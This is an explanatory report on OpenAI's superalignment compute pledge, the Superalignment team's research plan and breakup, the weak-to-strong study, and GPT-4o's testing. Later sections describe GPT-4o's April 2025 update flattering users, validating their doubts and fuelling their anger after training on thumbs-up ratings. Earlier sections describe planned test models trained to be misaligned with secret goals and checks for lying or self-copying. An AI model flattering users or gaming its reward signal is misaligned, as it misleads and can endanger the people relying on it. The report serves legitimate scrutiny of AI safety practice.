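OpenAI's computing power has in fact grown faster than this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures it in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. It estimates that OpenAI had access to 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. According to the *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI started from the electrical capacity that OpenAI has disclosed, which roughly tripled each year, and used Nvidia's sales to estimate which chips that electricity was powering. Newer chips do more work per watt, so computing power grew faster than electricity use.

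The estimates are rough. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million for the end of 2025. A second method, based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, produced almost the same result for that date but a figure about a third higher for the end of 2024.

Each year of the pledge runs from July to July, so the estimate for the end of a calendar year falls at the midpoint and can stand for the pledge year's average. The fourth year's figure is a forecast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, and projects that OpenAI's computing power will again grow about fourfold, which would bring it to about 7 million H100-equivalents. The table uses the estimate for the end of 2023 in place of C because OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed the July figure.

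| | Illustration | By electrical capacity | By computing power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total over four years | 40C | about 41C | about 89C |
| 20 percent of C each year | 2% of the total | 2% | 0.9% |
| 5 percent of C each year | 0.5% of the total | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Leaving out the forecast and stopping at mid-2026, the shares by computing power are 2.8 percent and 0.7 percent.

The largest uncertainty is C, because "secured" included orders. Friar writes that securing the best compute takes commitments years in advance, so OpenAI may have had far more on order in July 2023 than it was running. If its orders covered all the chips it would be running at the end of 2024, the more generous reading would come to 3.4 percent of the four-year total. In that case, OpenAI also could not reasonably have delivered the compute evenly, because a fifth of those chips would have taken three-quarters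 of its running capacity in the first year. That would have been a respectable reason for starting slowly, but OpenAI does not appear to have offered it.

On the simpler assumption, a fifth of the 2023 capacity is about 20,600 H100-equivalents. That was 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power in the pledge's first year, 5 percent in its second and just over 1 percent in its third. In the fourth it will be about 0.3 percent if the forecast holds. The pledge therefore required a large share of OpenAI's computing power only at the start, when GPT-4 was the best model available and the company depended on a single supplier of compute. Generous delivery in that year would have been strong evidence that OpenAI was using its lead to support safety work, but delivery in 2027 would be very weak evidence of this. With 7 million H100-equivalents, OpenAI could do all the computing it promised in a little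 over four days under the more generous reading, or in about one day under the 5 percent reading.

Though a small share, 20,600 H100s would have cost about $360 million a year to rent at the typical 2024 price, which Epoch AI puts at about $2 an hour each. Leike wrote at the time that the pledge was the largest investment in alignment ever made and probably exceeded everything humanity had previously spent on alignment research, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*. His claim is plausible at that rental price.

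One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI might be increasing its investment in capabilities much more than in alignment. Leike thought this was the wrong comparison and preferred to compare the pledge with earlier spending on alignment. He said the increase was much more than threefold. His comparison is the right one for judging how much research the compute could support, but the listener's is better for judging OpenAI's priorities.

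### Research and serving users

Much of the growth in OpenAI's compute went to running models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and just under $2 billion on serving users. By 2025 the split was roughly even, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI's research spending would rise to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI's total cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, which leaves about $7 billion for serving users. Spending on serving users therefore roughly quadrupled in a year, while research spending did not quite double. By itself this isn't evidence that OpenAI neglected safety, because a company with several hundred million users has to run its product for them, but it does show that the extra compute was most in demand for serving users.

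These figures are less certain than those for total compute. The 2024 split comes from documents that OpenAI gave investors that September, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents also spread some research costs over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. The figures leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

None of this shows how much went to safety, because research and development includes both alignment and work on improving ChatGPT. Research spending is still a fairer measure for judging the pledge, because alignment research competed most directly with other research. The $360 million a year would have been about 7 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that most research compute that year went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. Giving alignment more compute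 would therefore probably have meant cutting other experiments before delaying a major model.

### The senators' question

Kahn reported in May 2024 that the Superalignment team had never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, citing about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work. If they were right, OpenAI did not provide 20 percent in the first year. But they gave no figure for what the team did receive, so their account doesn't show whether OpenAI met the commitment under the 5 percent reading. Kahn's headline that OpenAI "never delivered" was premature, because OpenAI had three more years in which it could have provided a large amount of compute before 2027.

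On 22 July 2024 five members of the US Senate (2024), led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating instead. The letter cited both the original announcement and Kahn's article but misstated the pledge. It left out "secured to date", which made the promise sound larger, and it replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general, which made the promise easier to keep.

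Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later. He wrote that OpenAI had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it "had secured" to AI safety over several years, restoring a limit the senators had left out but keeping their broader description of the pledge's purpose. He said the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. His passage on the pledge gave no amount of compute, schedule or method of counting.

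The next day Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024). He introduced this with "as we said last july", so he was probably restating the old pledge loosely rather than making a new one. Read literally, though, his wording promised a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, far more than the original pledge did. He did nothing to correct the common misunderstanding of that pledge.

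Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety promises, called Kwon's answer "straightforward gaslighting". As far as he knew, everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood that the compute was for the Superalignment team. He also complained that OpenAI had let people keep confusing a fifth of its 2023 compute with a fifth of all its compute, and that Kwon's wording did little to correct this.

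Stein-Perlman later corrected the first part of his objection. After rereading the passage about many teams contributing, he accepted that OpenAI had promised the compute to superintelligence alignment rather than to one team. He still thought the promise excluded routine work on finishing models for release and the near-term work of the Safety Systems and Preparedness teams. He conceded that the literal wording might not require OpenAI to provide any compute until 2027, but argued that the company had broken the spirit of the pledge by denying the team compute and giving it no plan for when it would get more.

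His corrected position fits the evidence better than his first one or Kwon's. Kwon was right that the pledge extended beyond one team, as Leike had said publicly a year earlier. But Kwon also widened the kind of work that counted, contradicting the announcement, which treated the safety of current models as separate.

The wider definition makes the pledge very easy to meet. Leike told Filan in 2023 that OpenAI once had a "practical alignment" group working on its most capable models, and that after ChatGPT's success this work had spread to many teams and probably involved more than a hundred people. Much of it was product work on ChatGPT. If OpenAI counts that work as safety, it could reach a fifth of its 2023 compute without giving superintelligence alignment any more compute. Kwon's assurance that OpenAI was upholding the pledge may well have been true, but under his definition we can learn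 almost nothing from it about the company's priorities.

### What OpenAI would have to show by July 2027

The four years end on 5 July 2027. Leike told Filan that if the team missed its research goal, OpenAI would have to tell the public. In its announcement, OpenAI did not promise to do the same for the compute. But it should have most of the records needed to account for that compute, because Kahn's sources say it reassesses its compute budget every quarter.

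A useful accounting would start with the compute OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, separating the chips already in use from those on order. It would specify whether OpenAI had promised a share of those chips for four years or a fixed amount of computation. It would also give the amount used each year, because a four-year total could hide three years of little or no use. For the first year, it should show how much compute the Superalignment team requested and how much it received.

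It would also have to list the projects that OpenAI counted and separate superintelligence alignment from product safety. Product safety would include training ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests and most of the monitoring of models in use. The 20 percent that OpenAI's monitoring reportedly cost in 2026 is a different quantity, so it does not show whether OpenAI kept the pledge. An outside auditor should check the classification, since OpenAI could reach almost any total by moving work from one group to the other.

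If the end of 2023 again stands in for July, OpenAI would need to show that it spent the equivalent of about 82,000 H100s running for a full year on superintelligence alignment to meet the more generous reading. The 5 percent reading requires about 20,600. Both figures would rise in proportion if OpenAI's July 2023 orders were larger. OpenAI expects to have far more capacity than that by the deadline. Quartz (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI told investors its capacity would reach the low double digits of gigawatts within a year. That would be at least fifty times its capacity at the end of 2023.

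## The Superalignment team and its dissolution

Leike and Sutskever wanted so much compute because they planned to have AI do most of their research. Their team had about 20 people in July 2023. Leike told Filan that he expected about 30 by the end of the year and probably never more than a hundred. He expected what he called "millions of virtual people" to do the rest of the work.

### A plan to automate alignment research

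OpenAI trained ChatGPT largely by having people judge its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Leike expected the method to fail for systems much smarter than people, because it only works if the judges understand what the system is doing. He didn't know how to align such a system and didn't think anyone else did. He therefore wanted the team's automated researcher, which would be only about as capable as a person, to start by working out how to align a slightly better version of itself.

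He expected the wider AI field to automate running machine learning experiments. His team's job was to automate the work specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments were worth running. He estimated that if AI did 99 percent of the tasks, each human researcher could produce about a hundred times as much.

OpenAI described three stages. First, the team would train the automated researcher on work that people could not grade. Other AI systems would help with the grading, an approach called scalable oversight, and the team would study how well what a model learns from easy tasks carries over to hard ones. Second, the team would search the model automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in its internal workings. Third, it would deliberately train some models to be misaligned and test whether its checks caught them. Leike compared this stage to hiring someone to test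 a building's security. One of these models might have a harmless secret goal, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase, and the researchers would see how hard it was to catch.

All of this could use a great deal of compute. A larger model gives better criticism of another model's work, and a company with more chips can inspect more of a model's internals or run more copies of the automated researcher. Leike described the strategy as turning "compute into alignment". But in 2023 the greatest demand for compute was still to come. The team had tried using GPT-4 for alignment research, and Leike thought it wasn't smart enough to help much.

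In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) objected that a human-level alignment researcher would itself be an AGI. Filan similarly objected that an AI able to do this work would need to be creative, good at planning and expert in how AI systems go wrong, so anyone who could safely build it might have solved most of the problem already. Leike answered that the AI would not need long-term goals, because people could give it small tasks and combine the results. He also planned to measure separately how well a model could do dangerous things, such as lie or copy itself out of the company's control.

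Leike accepted that the same AI could speed up work on more capable models. He argued that if both fields got equal help from AI, alignment would still gain more, because far fewer people worked on it. Whether the help is equal depends on how a company divides its chips between the two. A company that ran a thousand automated researchers on its next product for every ten on alignment would widen the gap between the fields that Leike hoped to close.

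### Weak supervisors and strong models

The team's best-known result came in December 2023. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues) examined whether a weak supervisor can bring out the abilities of a much stronger model. No superhuman AI existed for people to supervise, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman AI.

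They had reason to hope it would work because a large model has usually learned a good deal about a task already, so the supervisor may only need to show it which task to do. The danger was that the large model would learn to copy its supervisor, including its mistakes.

Each experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
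2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on those flawed labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best score it could have reached.

The main measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (best score − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor gets 60 percent of questions right and the large model could get 90 percent, a student that scores 75 percent has recovered half the gap, while one that copies its supervisor perfectly has recovered none.

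Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 sets of language questions, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, and on chess puzzles that required finding the best move. They also tested the models on reward modelling, or predicting which of several chatbot answers people will prefer. OpenAI used reward models to train ChatGPT, so this test was the closest to its actual alignment work.

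| Task | Share recovered with plain fine-tuning | Effect of the best added technique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Improved results, especially for large students |
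| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points |

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. Rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the label, helped most on the language questions. For chess, the researchers used a series of models, each labelling examples for a somewhat larger one. For reward modelling, they first trained the student on the text of ChatGPT conversations, without showing it which answers people preferred. None of these techniques worked well on all three tasks.

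The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but the researchers could only find that moment by checking against the correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman AI would not have.

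In *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers, OpenAI announced that a model at the level of GPT-2 (2019) could draw out "most of GPT‑4’s capabilities". This was true only of the language questions. For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's existing training method would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

They also gave two reasons why their good results might be too optimistic. First, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors, but those students had never learned to imitate small models. A future AI trained on vast amounts of human writing could be very good at predicting human errors, and so at repeating them. Second, the models had probably seen many of the tasks in their training data, where people had already answered similar questions well. Superhuman knowledge would have no such human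 examples behind it, so it might be harder to draw out. As a partial check on the second problem, the team had an old image classifier supervise a newer vision model that had learned without labels, and the newer model still did much better than its supervisor.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and the experiment now matters mainly as a way of posing the problem. A peer-reviewed version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* appeared in 2024, and other researchers have since worked on the theory. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how well the student can do, based on how accurate the supervisor is, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and how the student is trained. The analysis also supports stopping training early, since too much training on weak labels teaches the student the errors in those labels. It explains part of what the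 OpenAI team saw, but the method still needs a fairly good supervisor.

The team's published work does not show that it needed a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute. Fine-tuning a model takes far less compute than training one from scratch, and Burns and colleagues said one advantage of their method was that it did not require the most expensive models. But a team short of chips can publish only the studies it has enough compute to run, and a source told Kahn that the shortage had held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

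### Who refused the compute

Between quarterly compute budgets, OpenAI researchers with a new project could request GPU capacity beyond their allotment, called "flex" compute. The half-dozen anonymous sources for Kahn's Fortune article said senior managers routinely rejected the Superalignment team's flex requests.

They said Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Murati later testified that Altman had misled her about whether a model needed a safety review, so indifference to safety among executives is too simple an explanation for the refusals.

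The sources wanted anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. People close to a team may also think it deserves more than it gets. But Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute, and OpenAI did not deny it when Kahn asked. The shortage is therefore well supported, though the reasons for it are much less clear.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said the problems grew worse after the board fired Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the firing. He remained an employee until May, but they said he never returned to work and had no access to the team's research. Kahn's sources denied some reports that he was still leading the team remotely. They said that without him, nobody on the team had enough influence to win arguments over compute. A sixth source disputed this and said the team had been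 short of compute from the beginning.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since the team's problems could have existed from the start and then got worse, but they differ on the cause. If the sixth source is right, OpenAI was already failing to support the team within months of making its 20 percent pledge, while Sutskever was still at work and on the board. Access to the promised chips depended heavily on Sutskever's standing with his colleagues if the other five are right. That would be a poor way to keep a public promise, but it would not mean that OpenAI had intended to break it.

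Competition from a better model cannot explain how the trouble started on either account, because GPT-4 was still in the lead throughout 2023.

### Whether chips were short for everyone

An innocent explanation is that OpenAI could not get enough chips for all its teams, and that executives refused the Superalignment team for the same reason they refused others. The number of people using ChatGPT each week roughly doubled between November 2023 and August 2024, and serving them used compute that could have gone to researchers. OpenAI also needed a great deal of compute to train its next models.

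Compute was almost certainly scarce to some degree, and the team probably competed for it mainly with other OpenAI researchers, including those building new models, rather than with ChatGPT's users. Most of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to research and development.

OpenAI's supply of chips was also growing quickly. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the company gained the equivalent of about 283,000 H100s during 2024. A fifth of the capacity it had at the end of 2023 would have equaled about 7 percent of that gain. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the new capacity arrived before the team broke up in May, so the comparison is unfair to OpenAI if most of it came late in the year. Still, it suggests that the shortage was temporary and that OpenAI could have given the team a date for receiving its chips.

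A shortage of chips was also foreseeable, as Leike showed when he explained the 20 percent figure to Filan. A promise to set aside chips is most useful when other teams want them too. If OpenAI kept its promise only when it had chips to spare, the promise gave alignment no priority.

The best test would be to compare how often managers rejected flex requests from the Superalignment team and from other teams. If they rejected most requests from everyone, the Superalignment team was unlucky in its timing. If they approved requests from teams working on the next model and rejected those from alignment researchers, they were putting the next model ahead of alignment. Kahn gives no figures for other teams, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any. Scarcity may explain many individual refusals, but it does not explain why alignment did not get higher priority despite the public promise.

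### May 2024 and after

OpenAI announced on Tuesday 14 May 2024 that Sutskever was leaving, as Metz (2024) reported in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Leike resigned the same day, according to Fortune (2024). Kahn's article dates the resignation to Friday, when Leike publicly explained it and criticised the company's priorities.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization* cites Bloomberg's report that Sutskever had disagreed with Altman over the pace of AI development, and that his exit was the last straw for Leike, who had been struggling to get resources for the team. In his farewell post, Sutskever said he was "confident" that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, Fortune (2024) noted. After leaving, he founded Safe Superintelligence. In October 2025, he said under oath in Musk's lawsuit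 that he had left because he had "a big new vision", according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. Neither remark supports the claim that he left because OpenAI had given his team too little compute, although farewell posts are usually polite and the founder of a new company has reason to talk about its vision.

By Friday 17 May, Bloomberg was reporting that OpenAI had dissolved the team. According to Kahn, the company told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them. Even after some departures, the team was close to the 30 people Leike had expected to have by the end of 2023. OpenAI had therefore given the team roughly the staff he planned for, but refused it the chips that were supposed to make such a small group productive.

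John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over as scientific lead for alignment. Fortune (2024) reported that by late August he had left too, along with Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, all main authors on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Counting Leike and Sutskever, at least five of the paper's twelve authors had left within nine months of its publication. Steven Bills, first author on a 2023 OpenAI study that used language models to explain the inner workings of other models, had also left. That was one of the methods the Superalignment plan relied on.

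OpenAI said it was redistributing the team's work across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Other safety staff stayed in their existing teams. Most work on the safety of current models had never belonged to Superalignment, so closing the team did little direct damage to that work. It did more damage to research on AI whose work people cannot check. Some of that research could continue in other teams, but no single team was now responsible for the four-year goal.

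One argument for spreading the researchers out was that those who work alongside a model's developers can test their ideas on it sooner. Leike had told Filan that working closely with other teams was one of the advantages of being at OpenAI, and that his team's methods should be useful on a model such as GPT-5. But researchers spread out this way also have to meet the developers' deadlines, and they have no team leader to request compute for work that may not produce results for years.

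### Altman and Brockman's reply

Altman first responded to Leike by writing "He's right" and adding that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it, according to Fast Company Middle East. On 18 May he and Brockman posted a longer defence, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reprinted in full.

They argued that nobody has a proven method for reaching AGI safely, so developers have to learn from the systems they build. As an example, they said OpenAI had worked hard to release GPT-4 safely, then kept improving its behaviour and the monitoring for abuse as it saw how people used it. They expected future AI to use tools and act on people's behalf, which would require much more safety work, and they accepted that this work might delay releases. They promised "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, and said OpenAI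 would keep doing safety research "targeting different timescales". They named scalable oversight among the hard problems left to solve. They did not mention the Superalignment team, its compute or the 20 percent pledge.

Kahn took the statement to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical work about future ones. There is a good argument for doing so, because a company that spends heavily on an imagined future system may prepare for the wrong one. Users found false answers and jailbreaks in ChatGPT that would have been hard to predict from theory, and Burns and colleagues could not be sure that their small models behaved enough like human supervisors for the results to carry over.

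The Superalignment team mainly ran experiments on the models of the day, and its weak-to-strong study was as empirical as any safety test. The disagreement was over which questions to study with those models. Testing a current model works if the testers can recognise a bad answer. The team was studying what happens when they can't, and its poor results on reward modelling gave OpenAI a reason to continue that work alongside its product tests.

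Leike had also explained in 2023 why a willingness to delay a release might not be enough. He imagined a finished model that was probably aligned and would earn a billion dollars a week. In his scenario, a few experts were still worried, so the company waited a week, then another, while their tests remained inconclusive and the pressure to release the model grew. He told Filan that the way to avoid this was to get much better at measuring how aligned a model is before the company has to decide.

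## GPT-4o: one week of testing in 2024 and a withdrawn update in 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Sutskever and Leike resigned. The "o" stands for "omni", because the model could handle text, images and audio. It was the first major model tested under OpenAI's new rules on catastrophic risk, and staff had only about a week to run the tests. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI had launched the update despite its testers' doubts, and mentions no deadline in its own account of what happened.

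### What the Preparedness Framework required

OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. The first version, which OpenAI revised in 2025, covered four such risks: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy (which includes a model's ability to copy itself), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff scored each model as low, medium, high or critical on each risk, both with and without safeguards.

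OpenAI would not release a model that scored above medium until safeguards had brought the score back down, as OpenAI (2024) explained eight days after GPT-4o's launch. A Safety Advisory Group drawn from several teams reviewed the results and made a recommendation. Company leaders made the decision, with oversight from the board, so the group could not order a delay. The framework also set no minimum testing period, so OpenAI could comply in a week.

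### The week of tests

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush the tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, cited three people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. It said OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began. One of the three complained that the company was planning its celebration before it knew whether the model was safe. Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass but were dismayed that the company treated its new rules as an afterthought.

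A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, gave the Post a more favourable account. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, but the timing had been "squeezed" and the team's feeling afterwards was "Let's not do it again." He had foreseen the problem and raised it in April with company leaders, including Murati. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held dry runs for a few weeks beforehand and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to stand by, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

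OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and would allow more time in future. In its statement of 21 May, seven weeks before the Post's article, OpenAI had already promised extra testing time before major launches.

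Both sides agree that staff finished the tests in a week, but they disagree about whether that was good enough. A party invitation is weak evidence, since companies often plan celebrations before a product is ready. The fallback plan is more informative, because it shows how firmly the leaders had fixed the date, though it also gave OpenAI a real alternative if the newest version failed. After a bad result, OpenAI would have switched to a different version of GPT-4o and probably still released it in May. The dry runs helped the team test faster, but they could not give the advisers more time to consider the results.

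The one-week figure covers only the framework's tests on the version OpenAI wanted to launch. More than 70 outside experts also red-teamed GPT-4o before release, work that began in early March according to the system card OpenAI later published. Comparing one week with GPT-4's six months of safety work therefore exaggerates the decline.

OpenAI delayed GPT-4o's new voice feature until the autumn to continue safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. The Decoder saw the delay as another sign of haste, because OpenAI's announcement had led many users to expect the feature immediately. But the delay is also the best evidence of restraint in this launch, because OpenAI held back something customers wanted.

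### Google's event and the launch date

Google opened its annual developer conference on 14 May, the day after the launch. The most specific claim that OpenAI chose its date to get ahead of Google's conference comes from Edelson PC, the law firm representing the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT. The firm's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, and that Altman moved the launch forward when he learned of Google's plans. It also alleges that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming.

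The lawyers cite no source for either allegation, and the Post's article contains neither. The preparedness team member told the Post that top executives fully supported his team. The complaint is also unreliable on some points that outsiders can check. For example, it says OpenAI forced out every director who had fired Altman, but D'Angelo stayed.

The allegation is still plausible. OpenAI had lost first place in model quality about ten weeks earlier, so it had reason to worry about competitors, though it had enough revenue to afford a longer test. Internal schedules showing that OpenAI chose the date because of Google's event would be strong evidence that competition over models shortened GPT-4o's testing.

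### What the system card found

OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card on 8 August 2024, twelve weeks after it released the model. There had been no such delay with GPT-4. Until the card came out, outsiders could not check the company's assurances against its test results.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o low on cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and medium on persuasion, which made its overall rating medium. The persuasion score only just crossed the threshold for medium. Political messages written by GPT-4o were no more persuasive than human-written ones overall, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. Under the framework, OpenAI could release a medium-risk model without adding safeguards.

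The employees who expected GPT-4o to pass were right. More time might have helped testers draw out abilities they had missed, but GPT-4o was only a small step up from earlier models on text, so a longer version of the same tests would probably have given the same ratings. The short testing period mostly damaged the framework itself, because staff learned during its first major use that the launch date took priority.

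The card also described a risk outside the framework's four categories. During early testing, OpenAI noticed people talking to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it. One said it was their last day together. OpenAI thought these cases looked harmless but wanted to study how such attachments might develop over longer periods.

### The update that flattered users

By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update of late April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health and make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

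The fault arose in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards the model for high-scoring answers. Several reward signals scored each answer on such things as whether it was correct, helpful and safe. For this update OpenAI added another signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Staff had tested the changes one by one, and each had looked like an improvement.

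The finished update then went through four kinds of checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests of usefulness | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported no failure |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's principles | Some testers felt the behaviour was "slightly off" |
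| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had to decide whether a few experts' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had scored well. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The testers' warnings were vague. None explicitly mentioned sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. But OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance, but eight months after the system card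 raised the subject, the company's pre-release checks included no test for either emotional reliance or sycophancy.

The trial with users was a poor substitute for such a test. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used similar ratings to judge the result. If people like flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the trial. A larger or longer trial using the same measures could have made OpenAI more confident in a wrong conclusion.

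OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and watched the early results over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst of the behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the episode, says the product had 500 million weekly users. The response was fast for a product of that size, but a very large number of people still had access to the faulty version for several days. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

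OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates. Most importantly, it said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trials looked good. Previously, it had mostly used its tests for deception and false answers to track progress. The new rule gives testers some of the authority they lacked in April, but outsiders cannot easily see how often OpenAI blocks an update.

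OpenAI's trust in a measure of ChatGPT's popularity seems to explain this failure better than fear of a competitor does. ChatGPT was far ahead in users, and OpenAI gave no sign of hurrying to beat anyone.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to confide in it. They allege that it gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see warning signs, and offered to help write a farewell note. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the central question was whether OpenAI and Altman had rushed out an unsafe product to get ahead of other AI companies.

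OpenAI responded in November 2025, calling Adam Raine's death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back years before he first used it. The two sides' descriptions of the chats could both be accurate, since over thousands of messages a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still give dangerous answers.

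Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update came out, so that update played no part in his death. In the amended complaint, the family's lawyers try to show that GPT-4o was built to flatter by quoting OpenAI's admission that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing the later update. The family's case has to rest on how GPT-4o behaved before that update.

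The Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center brought seven more suits in November 2025. They claimed that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Five of the first eight cases, including Raine, concern deaths. The dead were aged 16 to 48, and two were minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The other three cases were brought by survivors who allege psychological harm.

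These plaintiffs describe warnings about sycophancy, while the Washington Post's sources criticized rushed tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons. The plaintiffs will need documents or witnesses to prove that OpenAI staff also warned about sycophancy before the launch. Where their legal complaints repeat the Post's account of the one-week test, they add no independent evidence for it.

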